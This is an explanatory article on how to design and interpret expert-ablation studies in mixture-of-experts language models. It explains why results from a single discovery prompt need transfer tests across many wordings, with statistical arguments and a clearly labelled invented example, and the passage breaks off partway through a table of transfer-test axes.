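# Single-prompt ablation studies of language models: what they can claim, and how transfer tests limit the claim

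## What is an expert ablation, and what is a single-prompt design?

In an ablation study, researchers switch off part of a system and observe which behaviour suffers. In work on language models, the part is usually a set of internal components, and the aim is to learn which of them the model needs for a given task, such as adding two numbers or recalling a fact. Neurologists have long used a similar method, inferring what a brain region does from what patients lose when a stroke or injury destroys it, and some machine-learning papers borrow their word "lesion". In a single-prompt ablation study, researchers choose the components by recording the model's activity on one prompt, varying only the task inside it, and then switch those components off. How widely the result applies depends first on exactly what they switched off and how they chose it.

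### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. In a conventional model, each layer has one large feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), a paper on steering MoE models, covers four open models and lists some current sizes. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 per layer for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 experts each and also runs 8 per layer, plus one shared expert that processes every token. GPT-OSS-120B runs 4 of 128 experts per layer.

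A small component called the router makes the choice. It computes one score per expert from the hidden state $x$, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest weights, runs them on $x$ and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, write the layer's output as

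$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ its routing weight. Experts outside the top $k$ contribute nothing for that token. Some models use the softmax weights as they come, so that the $k$ surviving weights sum to less than one. Others rescale them to sum to exactly one, a detail that matters once experts go missing.

The formula does not assign subjects to experts, although the word "expert" suggests a specialist. The router learns which experts to choose during training, usually with an added penalty for using them unevenly. That penalty spreads tokens over many experts whether or not those experts do different things.

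### Two ways to switch an expert off

*Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take both images and text, uses both of the common methods. The first, which the paper calls re-routing, sets the router scores of the ablated experts to minus infinity before the layer picks its top $k$. The softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, the layer never selects those experts, and each token goes to its next-best experts instead. The second method leaves the routing alone and replaces the outputs of the ablated experts with zero.

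A toy layer with four experts, two of which run per token, shows the difference. For one token, the softmax weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model rescales the top two to sum to one. A researcher then ablates expert 1.

| | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | Weight of expert 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | 0.625 | 0.375 | not selected | 1.000 |
| Output zeroed | removed | 0.375 | not selected | 0.375 |
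| Output zeroed, remaining weight rescaled | removed | 1.000 | not selected | 1.000 |
| Router score masked | removed | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

Zeroing removes expert 1's contribution, $0.625\,E_1(x)$, and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, so it measures what the expert contributed under the model's original routing. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, measure expert contributions this way and describe their results as conditional on the observed routing. Masking tests whether the model can manage without the expert when others may take its place. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) splits the effect of such a removal into the lost contribution and a rerouting residual, which comes from the changed weights of the surviving experts and the output of the replacement.

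*UniPool* (2026) reports a test on three MoE models that replaced the learned router of one deep layer at a time with random assignment. Accuracy over five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points on average, so experts in the same layer can often stand in for each other. An expert set may therefore contribute to the intact model even if masking it barely lowers accuracy, so harmless masking shows only that the set is replaceable, which is a weaker claim than that it is idle.

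Zeroing has the opposite weakness. In the table, it reduces the sum of the weights from 1 to 0.375, so later layers receive input on a scale that may have been rare in training. Some of the damage may come from this change of scale and have little to do with what the expert computed. Rescaling the remaining weights restores the sum to 1 but multiplies the weight of expert 2 by 2.7. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B fine-tuned with and without such rescaling and found consistently lower accuracy with it, probably because pre-training calibrates the sum of the weights, the paper suggests. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) compared four ways of disabling the same experts and found that rescaling the remaining ones raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts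 text) the most.

Masking avoids most of this in models that rescale their weights, because the layer still combines the usual number of experts with weights that sum to one. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) give this reason in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* for using a variant that lowers an ablated expert's score to the smallest in the layer. The method may make little difference in practice. Ge and colleagues removed 727 experts from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B by masking and again by zeroing, and the results showed the same pattern. But a reader cannot know that in advance, so a paper should specify which method it used.

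Both methods affect later layers as well as the one where they act. A changed output alters the hidden state that the next layer receives, and the router there may then pick different experts. An ablation result therefore always includes effects on the rest of the computation.

### Choosing an expert set, and checking it against chance

With hundreds or thousands of experts in a model, testing every combination is out of the question, and researchers need a rule for choosing which to ablate. The usual raw material is the routing record. They run the model on examples of the task and note, for every token and every layer, which experts the router selected. From this they compute each expert's routing frequency, the share of tokens that it processed:

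$$f_{l,e}(\text{task}) = \frac{\text{number of tokens for which layer } l \text{ selects expert } e}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

If a layer runs 8 of 64 experts and uses them all evenly, every expert has a frequency of 12.5%. A high frequency alone says little about the task, since some experts are busy with almost any text. The researchers therefore compute the same frequencies on comparison material and subtract:

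$$d_{l,e} = f_{l,e}(\text{task}) - f_{l,e}(\text{comparison})$$

Then they keep the experts with the largest rise. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, did this for mathematics. They used general-purpose sentences as the comparison and kept every expert whose frequency rose by more than a threshold. In GPT-OSS-20B, a threshold of 0.3, or 30 percentage points, left nine experts in the middle layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) instead selects a fixed number of experts per layer for each language, ranking them by frequency rather than by the rise.

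Each token selects $k$ experts, so the frequencies in a layer add up to $k$ for any text, and the rises from one material to the other add up to zero. Some experts must therefore have a positive rise unless the two materials use each expert equally often. Because the method picks a fixed number of experts per layer, even two random halves of the same material would yield a full set of "specialists", so being in the set is no evidence that an expert matters.

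Heavy use doesn't show that an expert matters, either. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics, including routing frequency, that researchers use to decide which experts a model can spare. They tested each statistic at five layers in each of three models. For each of these 60 combinations, they took 200 token positions and compared the damage from ablating the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic with the damage from ablating the one that ranked lowest. The higher-ranked expert did not reliably matter more in any of the 60. On a larger scale, removing all 727 experts in Ge and colleagues' study lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, even though the group seemed specialized for vision, with image tokens making a quarter of their selections from it and text tokens hardly any.

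Researchers therefore have to ablate the chosen set and compare the damage with the damage from ablating random sets. Switching off any 48 experts disturbs a model somewhat, and a drop in accuracy after removing the chosen set could be no more than that. To measure this general disturbance, the researchers draw several random sets with as many experts in each layer as the chosen set, ablate them by the same method, and average the damage. In a fact-recall study, Bandarkar and colleagues picked about 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and about 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ablating them turned 48.0% and 35.5% of the originally correct answers into wrong ones, against 5.0% and 4.4% for random sets of the same size.

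Sometimes removing chosen experts does not do clearly more damage than removing random ones. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ablated six families of experts in Cohere's Command A+ and required each to do more damage than the average random set plus two standard deviations. Removing the Arabic family raised the model's prediction error on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token (a nat is a logarithmic unit of this error), far above the threshold of 0.64. Removing the general reasoning family raised the error on reasoning material by only 0.10, below the threshold of 0.19. Without a control, that increase would have counted as a small effect.

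Matching the random sets layer by layer matters because the effect of ablating an expert can depend on its layer. In OLMoE, one of the models that Engmann and colleagues examined, ablating a single expert shifted the hidden state 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. A random set with too many early-layer experts would look harmless because of its layers rather than its relevance to the task.

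Even a matched random control is somewhat lenient. Most experts are inactive on most tokens, so removing a random set does little damage partly because the model was hardly using it, whereas the chosen set is active by construction. Lu and colleagues use a stricter control, comparing the tested expert only with others that the router selected for the same prompt in the same layer. Their experiment reverses an ablation. They disrupt the model's recall of a fact with noise, then restore one expert's undisturbed contribution and measure how much of the preference for the correct answer returns. In Mixtral-8x7B, restoring the tested expert brought back a little of that preference, but less than restoring the other active experts did on average.

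### One prompt, two tasks

In a single-prompt design, researchers choose the expert set from the model's routing on one prompt, the discovery prompt. For the comparison, they change only the task inside that prompt. "Prompt" here means a fixed wording with a slot, so they can still test hundreds of items in the same sentence.

The second restriction avoids a problem with broader comparisons. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues compared mathematics questions with general sentences, which differed in subject but also in length, number of digits and whether they asked a question. Any of these differences could raise an expert's frequency. Format alone can have a large effect on which components a method selects. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected the most important neurons, the individual units that make up an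 expert, for the same content in two formats, multiple-choice questions and free text generation. Two multiple-choice samples shared 67% of the selected neurons and two generation samples shared 61%, but the overlap between the two formats was 35%. A study that compared multiple-choice arithmetic with free-form copying would therefore select many components because of the multiple-choice format as well as the arithmetic.

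Using one prompt for both tasks removes most of these differences. The instruction and the required form of answer are identical, and the length is too if the researchers fill the slot with the same number of tokens for each task. If an expert's frequency then rises, the instruction's wording cannot be the cause. Because the answers take the same form, researchers can score both tasks by the same rule. A model that merely stopped following the instruction would fail at both.

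In their fact-recall study, Bandarkar and colleagues also choose a separate set of experts for a very narrow target, a single question. They ask the model that question in 12 to 42 languages and look for experts that were more active when the answer was right. A single-prompt set instead comes from many items in one wording.

The following example and its figures are invented. A model has 24 MoE layers with 64 experts each, 1,536 in all. Prompt A reads "Answer with one number:" followed by either an addition problem, such as 47 + 25, or, as the control task, a number to copy. The researchers run many items of both kinds and compute how much each expert's routing frequency rises from copying to addition. For example, an expert in layer 9 that processes 31% of the tokens in the addition items and 12% in the copying items has a rise of 19 percentage points. In every layer, the researchers select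 the two experts with the largest rise. These 48 experts, about 3% of the total, form the set S_A.

They then mask S_A and run prompt A again. Accuracy on addition falls from 90% to 40%. Masking random sets of two experts per layer lowers it by 5 points, so general disturbance accounts for only about 5 of the 50 points lost. Masking S_A lowers accuracy on copying, the control task, by 4 points. The ablation is therefore selective, meaning that it harms the target task much more than the control task. Before running their ablations, Salomone and colleagues set a numerical rule for selectivity, which requires the worst damage to any other task to be at most a third of the damage to the target. Here the limit would be almost 17 points, well above the 4 points lost on copying.

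It is tempting to conclude: "these are the model's addition experts." On prompt A the evidence for S_A is good. The sentence, however, takes several further things for granted:

- Addition is what separates the two tasks. The addition items also contain a plus sign and a second number, and the copying items contain neither.
- The experts in S_A carry out the addition. They might instead supply something that addition needs on this prompt, such as keeping the two numbers apart.
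- S_A is the set, and not one of several that would do. The model still gets 40% of the sums right without it, so other parts of the network can add too, and a rule that kept three experts per layer might have caused a larger drop.
- The random sets were a fair comparison, although the router uses the experts in S_A more than most during addition.
- The result does not hinge on masking. With the outputs zeroed, both the 50 points and the 4 could come out differently.
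- The same experts matter when the request for a sum has another wording, or sits in a story about apples or a column of figures. All the measurements come from prompt A, and the router may send the tokens of a differently worded request to other experts.

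## Why can one prompt not speak for a task?

In the invented example, masking S_A lowered accuracy on addition by 50 points on prompt A. To generalize from that prompt to addition, researchers need to know how much the effect depends on wording, which they can't learn from a single wording.

### Separating the task from its wording

An expert's routing frequency for task $t$ in wording $w$ is the sum of four terms:

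$$f(t,w) = b + T_t + W_w + I_{t,w}$$

The baseline $b$ is how busy the expert is with text of any kind. $T_t$ is what the task adds in every wording, and $W_w$ is what the wording adds whatever the task. The interaction $I_{t,w}$ is the remainder: extra or missing use that occurs only when this task appears in this wording. Researchers who subtract copying from addition within prompt A get

$$d(A) = (T_{\text{add}} - T_{\text{copy}}) + (I_{\text{add},A} - I_{\text{copy},A})$$

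The baseline and the wording term cancel, which makes the single-prompt design attractive, but the interaction does not. The frequency of the expert in layer 9 rises from 12% on copying to 31% on addition. The task difference might account for all 19 points, or for only 4, with the other 15 coming from the interaction. If it accounts for only 4, the rise would shrink to 1 point on a prompt B where the interaction difference is −3 points. We would measure the same 12% and 31% on prompt A either way. Running more sums through prompt A doesn't help, because every sum carries the same interaction term.

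The same argument applies to the damage from an ablation. The 50 points lost on prompt A are the average loss over all wordings plus an effect specific to A, and we can separate the two only by testing more wordings.

Interactions of this kind could in principle be negligible. The way routers work gives some reason to expect them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that a router is a linear map: it multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

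$$\lVert P x_i - P x_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

so tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same scores, and mostly the same experts. (The paper proves a tighter version, which concentrates on the directions in which hidden states vary most.) But the hidden state of a token depends on its surroundings. Attention, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens, mixes the preceding text into it. Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code and recorded the routing in GPT-OSS-20B. The two uses of the word shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence gave a similar result when they moved it from an everyday context to a medical one.

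The same inequality also limits the problem, because a rewording that barely changes the hidden states of the number tokens can barely change their router scores. The mathematics doesn't determine how much a given rewording changes the hidden states, so researchers have to measure it.

Large interactions do occur at the level of answers. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in a list of mangos and peaches. One wording put the question before the list, and the other put it after. Each percentage below comes from 500 freshly drawn lists.

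| List length | Correct, question first | Correct, list first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 7.6 |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 27.4 |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 28.0 |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 31.2 |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 8.4 |

GPT-4's accuracy at counting 20 items is 40.8 points lower than at counting 10 when the question comes first, but only 20.4 points lower, half as much, when the list comes first. Some of the unevenness in the table is unavoidable, since accuracies near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its counting ability is only of historical interest. The example still shows that comparing tasks under one wording can miss how much the difference between them depends on that wording.

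### What the task comparison leaves open

Suppose that the interaction were zero and the whole effect came from the task. The name "addition experts" would still be premature, because addition differs from copying in several respects at once. Other tasks in the same slot would separate some of them:

| Task in the slot | Two numbers in the prompt | Answer absent from the prompt | Arithmetic | Addition |
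|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 47 | no | no | no | no |
| Give the larger of 47 and 25 | yes | no | no | no |
| Reverse the digits of 47 | no | yes | no | no |
| 47 − 25 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 47 + 25 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

S_A might contribute to any task with two numbers, or to any answer the model has to compute. If masking S_A also lowered accuracy on subtraction by 45 points, "addition experts" would be the wrong name, even though every figure from the original experiment would still be correct.

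Difficulty is a harder confound to remove. Copying a number is so easy that a model can probably lose much of its capacity before it makes a mistake, but the intact model gets only 90% of additions right, so a smaller loss would probably lower its addition score. Experts that contribute a little to every task could therefore look selective for addition. The random sets don't rule this out, because the model hardly used most of the experts in them. A better check is a task without arithmetic on which the intact model also scores about 90%.

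Ge and colleagues found both kinds of ambiguity in their study of models that take images and text. They listed the 16 experts that image tokens use most in each layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Of these, 424 also serve text, and removing them lowered accuracy on eight sets of image questions by 31.5 points on average. Masking the same 424 only at text tokens lowered accuracy by 22 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions without images, so the image results alone would not justify calling them visual experts.

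Their other case concerns experts that image tokens use and text tokens almost never use. ASCII art, a drawing made of typed characters, was routed to these experts far more often than captions of the same objects were, even though the model received it as text. When the researchers shuffled the characters in each line, which destroyed the drawings, the routing hardly changed. The experts evidently respond to strings of characters that aren't language, rather than to shapes. Here, too, the description of an expert set changed because of one extra condition that a comparison of two tasks doesn't include.

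### Why more items do not replace more prompts

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the sampling side of this problem as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment that goes back to Coleman (1964). Two researchers want to know whether people spell nouns or verbs better, when in fact there is no difference. Each draws some nouns and verbs at random and tests many participants on them. One finds a significant advantage for nouns, and the other, using different words, finds a significant advantage for verbs. Their arithmetic is correct, but some words are easier to spell than others, and each researcher happened to draw a list that favoured one side. Testing more participants would only have made each researcher more certain of a result about their own list.

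It is a mistake to treat the words in an experiment as fixed, as if any other list would have given the same result, when they are a sample from a large population. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to estimate how often such experiments find an effect that does not exist. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false alarms at least ten times as often as intended.

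In a single-prompt ablation study, the sums correspond to the participants and the wording to the word list. Testing a thousand sums in one sentence shows what S_A does in that sentence, but it provides only one observation of how the effect varies between sentences. Neuroscientists call a similar mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations, such as several from the same animal, as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%.

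A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $\mu$ be the average effect of ablating S_A over all wordings of the task. The effect in any particular wording deviates from $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and within a wording the results for single items scatter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If researchers test $J$ randomly drawn prompts with $n$ items each and average everything, the variance of the result is

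$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Jn}$$

Only the term on the right contains $n$, so adding items per prompt shrinks that term towards zero but leaves $\tau^2/J$ unchanged. As an illustration, suppose $\tau$ = 15 points, which is a guess, and $\sigma$ = 50 points, which fits the invented example. If masking turns half of the items from right to wrong and leaves the other half unchanged, the item scores have a standard deviation of exactly 50 points.

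| Prompts | Items per prompt | Standard error (points) | Standard error if one ignores $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Using a hundred times as many items on one prompt reduces the error by less than a tenth of a point. Spreading the original thousand items over ten prompts cuts the error to a third with the same number of model runs. The right-hand column shows the error a researcher would report using the usual margin-of-error formula, which takes account of the number of items but not the number of prompts. With one prompt and 1,000 items, the reported error is almost ten times too small. Ball and colleagues conclude from their counting experiment that the usual margin is only a lower bound. The formula gives a margin of about 4 points for the 48.2% in the table above, but moving the question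 changed the result by 28 points.

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the wordings the claim covers. Ten paraphrases written by one person tend to resemble each other, and when they do, they provide less information than ten independent prompts would. Prompt A is a more serious problem because the researchers used it to choose S_A, so it isn't a random draw at all.

Matching the materials answers only part of Clark's argument. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), who pointed out that researchers rarely pick words at random, and that most of the bias disappears if they match the nouns and verbs carefully or show every word in every condition. Single-prompt designs match materials as closely as possible by using the same sentence for both tasks. This removes differences in how hard the materials are to begin with, which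 is the wording term $W_w$. It does not remove the interaction, which is how much the effect itself changes from one wording to the next, as described by the standard deviation $\tau$.

### How large is the variation between prompts?

Nobody can estimate $\tau$ from one prompt, since a single value has no spread. Other studies give a rough idea of the range, though they measure models' answers rather than the effects of ablations. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list unusual uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten prompts, 100 times per prompt, and then split the variance of the results by source.

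| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Combinations of model and prompt accounted for 12% of the total variance in originality, which was most of the remaining variance. For instance, Grok 4.1 ranked first among the models on a prompt that told it to be the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh on other prompts.

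The prompt's share of the variance thus differed almost ninefold between two measurements of the same answers, so a researcher can't take a value for $\tau$ from a study that measured something else. The study is also limited to one task and ten deliberately chosen prompts. Four of these were minor variations of the standard prompt, with a paraphrase, a format restriction, a new order or typing errors, and they produced about the same originality as the standard prompt. The large share for prompts came mainly from strategies such as the creative persona, which ask for something different. In the counting experiment, by contrast, merely changing the order lowered GPT-4's score by up to 31 points, so a rewording that seems minor can still have a large effect. Perhaps an average over dozens of ideas is more stable than a single number that is either right or wrong.

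Better statistics can also change a published conclusion. GSM-Symbolic took 100 grade-school mathematics questions, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and found that 25 models did worse on the new versions. It interpreted this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models. It gave each of the 100 questions its own baseline difficulty and resampled whole questions, so that 50 versions of one question no longer counted as 50 independent results. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. The 5,000 items therefore gave much weaker support than their number suggested, and an apparently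 neutral rewording had also changed the arithmetic. The models without a significant change may still have been affected, since 100 questions can be too few to detect one.

An ablation study uses prompts both to choose a set of experts and to test it, and the number of prompts matters for each. Testing S_A on 50 wordings shows how far the effect of that set extends, but the researchers still chose the set from one prompt. If they had started from a word problem about apples, the same procedure might have given them 48 largely different experts, and the 50 tests would not reveal this. Researchers need many test prompts to support a claim about S_A. To support a claim about "the addition experts", or about the reliability of the selection method, they also need many discovery prompts so that they can compare the resulting sets.

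### Choosing and testing on the same data

When researchers pick the largest of many noisy measurements, they are partly selecting for noise. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, none of which has anything to do with addition. If researchers measure each expert on a limited number of items, the rises will scatter around zero, say with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of the 64 will then be about 7 points on average. If the researchers measure that expert again on new items, its rise will be zero on average.

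Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned brain researchers against this practice, which they called double dipping. In their field, it means using the same data to select part of the brain and to measure the effect there. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the problem. The simulated region responded equally to two conditions, A and B. The researchers located the region by looking for points that responded more to A than to a further condition, D. When they then compared A with B on the same data, they found a significant difference (p < 0.01), but the distortion disappeared on independent data. The selection had favoured points where noise happened to raise the response to A, and the same noise was still present when they compared A with B on the original data.

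The guide *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a version of this problem that involves no search. Researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first reading was low by chance, and a second reading would have been higher without any manipulation.

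S_A avoids the crudest form of this error because the researchers chose it by routing frequency and judged it by accuracy. But their result is still partly circular if they tried two, three and four experts per layer and kept the number that gave the largest drop on addition, or if they tried several wordings of the prompt and published the one with the clearest effect. In both cases they selected on the result they reported. A search that ablates experts one by one and keeps the most damaging is entirely circular unless the researchers test the final set on new items. Comparison with random sets does not correct for this selection, because nobody picked the random sets for their results on these items.

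The remedy is a held-out split, in which researchers choose the set and settle every other detail on one half of the items, then measure the damage on the other half. Alternatively, they can choose the set independently of the data, for example by taking it from an earlier paper. For a single-prompt study with many items, a split is easy to make and will often barely change the result. With 1,000 tokens per task, a rise of 19 points is about ten times its sampling error, so the particular choice of sums can't explain it.

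It may well be an accident of the wording, and a split of the items does nothing about that. Both halves contain the sentence "Answer with one number:", so the interaction with this sentence is present in the half used for choosing and again in the half used for testing. The researchers ranked the experts by their rise on prompt A, and that ranking favours experts with a large interaction on A in the same way that it favours lucky noise. Suppose that across the experts of a layer the true task differences have a variance of $a^2$ and the interaction differences a variance of $b^2$, that both follow a normal distribution around zero, and that they are independent of each other and from prompt to prompt. An expert with a rise of $d(A)$ on the discovery prompt then has an expected rise on a new prompt B of

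$$E[d(B)] = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}\; d(A)$$

If the task and the interaction have equal variances, the factor is one half, and the layer-9 expert's 19 points shrink to an expected 9.5. Testing more items on prompt A doesn't change the factor, but choosing the experts by their average rise over $J$ discovery prompts increases it, because averaging divides the interaction variance $b^2$ by $J$. With ten prompts and equal variances, the factor grows from 50% to 91%. To remove the bias in the test itself, researchers have to hold out whole prompts.

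### Why routing on a new prompt is no shortcut

Running an ablation on many prompts takes time, whereas collecting routing records takes almost none. These records show whether the experts of S_A are also active when addition is worded differently, but not whether the model needs them there, because an expert can be used without being needed. Engmann and colleagues found no routing statistic that reliably identified the more important of two active experts, and the details of their audit show why.

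The statistics they tested, such as how often the router selects an expert, are averages over a whole body of text. The difference between high-ranked and low-ranked experts stayed below 0.23 standard deviations in all 60 combinations, and its sign changed from layer to layer. As a check on the method, they also ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them at the token being tested. This ranking predicted importance in the last layer of OLMoE (a difference of 0.231 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.37), but not in the other two models. So the one useful signal was specific to the individual token, and averaging over many tokens loses it.

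Redundancy explains much of the rest, because no statistic can pick out the important experts when nearly any expert can be removed without harm. OLMoE runs eight experts per token. Removing up to seven of them in a single layer raised the prediction error by less than 0.09 nats on average in the layers tested among the first ten, and by 0.43 nats in the last layer.

With only 200 positions per combination, the audit's intervals are wide. The paper claims only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect, so a weak positive effect is still possible. The audit also removed single experts at single tokens of ordinary text. Masking 48 experts at once, at every token of a sum, is a much larger intervention, and experts that can replace each other when one is removed may not be able to when many are.

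The study by Ge and colleagues fills that gap, since it removed hundreds of experts together. Its 727 vision-exclusive experts, whose removal from Qwen3-VL cost less than a point, were even easier to spare than random sets of the same size, which cost 2.4 points. The clearest comparison comes from the 16 experts per layer that image tokens use most. Some of them serve almost only images, and the others serve text as well:

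| Experts removed | Share of image-token selections | Loss over eight sets of image questions |
|---|---|---|
| 344 that only image tokens use | 16.5% | 0.7 points |
| 424 that text tokens also use | 17.7% | 31.5 points |

According to the routing record, image tokens rely on the two groups almost equally, but the damage from masking them differs by a factor of 45. The vision-exclusive experts process the informative parts of an image and produce outputs of ordinary size, so low-quality input does not explain the difference either. Masking the 424 experts only at image tokens lowered the score by 1.0 point, while masking them at the question and answer tokens lowered it by 30.0. An expert can therefore be used heavily in one part of a prompt but matter most in another. This pattern varies between models. Silencing every expert at image tokens lowered the score by 3 points in Qwen3-VL and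 25.5 in Gemma-4, although Gemma-4's vision-exclusive experts were also dispensable.

Load balancing, the pressure during training to use all experts evenly, probably explains why some experts are busy but dispensable. In another model, Kimi-VL, the balancing is a small correction to each expert's score. When the researchers switched off this correction, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, so most of these specialists were a by-product of the balancing. Accuracy stayed within the noise of the tests.

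Similar routing on two prompts is also weak evidence because routing is fairly similar on most prompts. Wang and colleagues took 30 questions from a mathematics competition, each with solutions written by many different models, and compared which experts the solutions activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts, enough to cover 80% of all selections. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either. Two solutions to different questions by the same model had an overlap of about 60%, as did two solutions to the same question by different models. For lists of equal length, a 60% overlap means that three quarters of the experts on one list are also on the other. Changing the question therefore affected the routing no more than changing which model wrote the solution. All 30 questions were mathematical,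 so part of the overlap may reflect their common subject, and questions from unrelated fields might overlap less. Even so, a 60% overlap between two addition prompts would not be evidence of routing specific to addition.

Routing can also change between reading a prompt and answering it. In one model, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of related requests and found almost identical expert use while the model read them. Once it began to write, some pairs stayed close and others diverged, and nothing in the routing of the prompts predicted which. This can affect a set of experts chosen from very little text, as a pruning experiment on GPT-OSS-20B shows. The researchers wrote a single paragraph, recorded which experts the model used on it, and kept only the 12 most used of 32 in each of the last two layers. On prompts from four different topics, the model's prediction error rose by less than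 10%, so the 20 experts removed from each layer looked superfluous. When the researchers added the model's answers to the text, the error rose substantially. In the invented example, the answer is one short number, so nearly all the tokens used to calculate the frequencies of S_A come from the prompt. If the prompt asked the model to show its working, most of the computation would shift to tokens that the researchers never recorded.

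If the router never selects an expert on a new prompt, the routing record is enough to show that zeroing that expert there wouldn't change the output. The record doesn't show whether the model needs the experts that the router does select, so the researchers have to ablate the set on the new prompt to find out.

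## How is a transfer test built and scored?

In a transfer test, researchers ablate S_A on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In the invented example, prompt B presents the same additions as word problems, such as "Mia has 47 apples and picks 25 more. How many apples does she have now?" The sums are no harder, so harder arithmetic can't explain a different result.

The ablation is easy to run, but its result is hard to interpret because a loss on prompt B, whether small or large, can have several causes. Each step of the procedure guards against a particular false conclusion.

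1. Freeze the set. Before running anything on a new prompt, the researchers record which 48 experts belong to S_A, how they will ablate them and how they will score the answers. If they could still exchange a few experts after seeing the results on prompt B, they would be choosing a new set there, and might report a second discovery as transfer.

2. Name the population of prompts that the claim covers, for example "additions of two numbers below 100, in English, in any wording found in schoolbooks". Otherwise, success on five near-copies of prompt A could pass for success on addition in general, and the researchers could dismiss any failure as outside what they meant.

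3. Draw the new prompts from that population along stated axes, such as paraphrase, format, topic, language and task. Prompts that people make up as they go along tend to resemble the discovery prompt, which makes a set look more general than it is.

4. Check that the intact model still shows the behaviour. It solves 88% of the additions on prompt B, close to its 90% on prompt A. If it solved only 10%, no ablation could cost more than 10 points, and the researchers might conclude that the model no longer needed S_A when in fact it could hardly do the task.

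5. Decide what will count as failure and what as success before running the ablations, as Salomone and colleagues did with their selectivity rule. A loss of 8 points can look like a modest effect to someone who hoped for transfer and like nothing to someone who didn't.

6. Ablate three kinds of set on the same items: the frozen set S_A, random sets with the same number of experts in each layer, and the native set S_B, which the researchers find by applying the original method to prompt B. Without the random sets, they could mistake general disturbance for transfer. Without the native set, they could blame S_A for a weak effect on a prompt where no set of this size does much damage.

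7. Score other behaviours besides the named one. On prompt B, the control task could be a story that mentions a number and asks for it back. If ablating a frozen set cost 40 points on the additions and 38 on this task, it would have impaired the reading of stories, and the loss on addition would not show that a role in addition had carried over.

### Choosing the new prompts

For a claim about addition experts, the axes might look like this. The claim predicts that the effect will carry over on every axis except the last:

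| Axis | Example of a new prompt | Expected loss if S_A holds the addition experts |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Reply with just the sum: 47 + 25" | large |
| Format | the two numbers in a column, with four answers to choose from | large |
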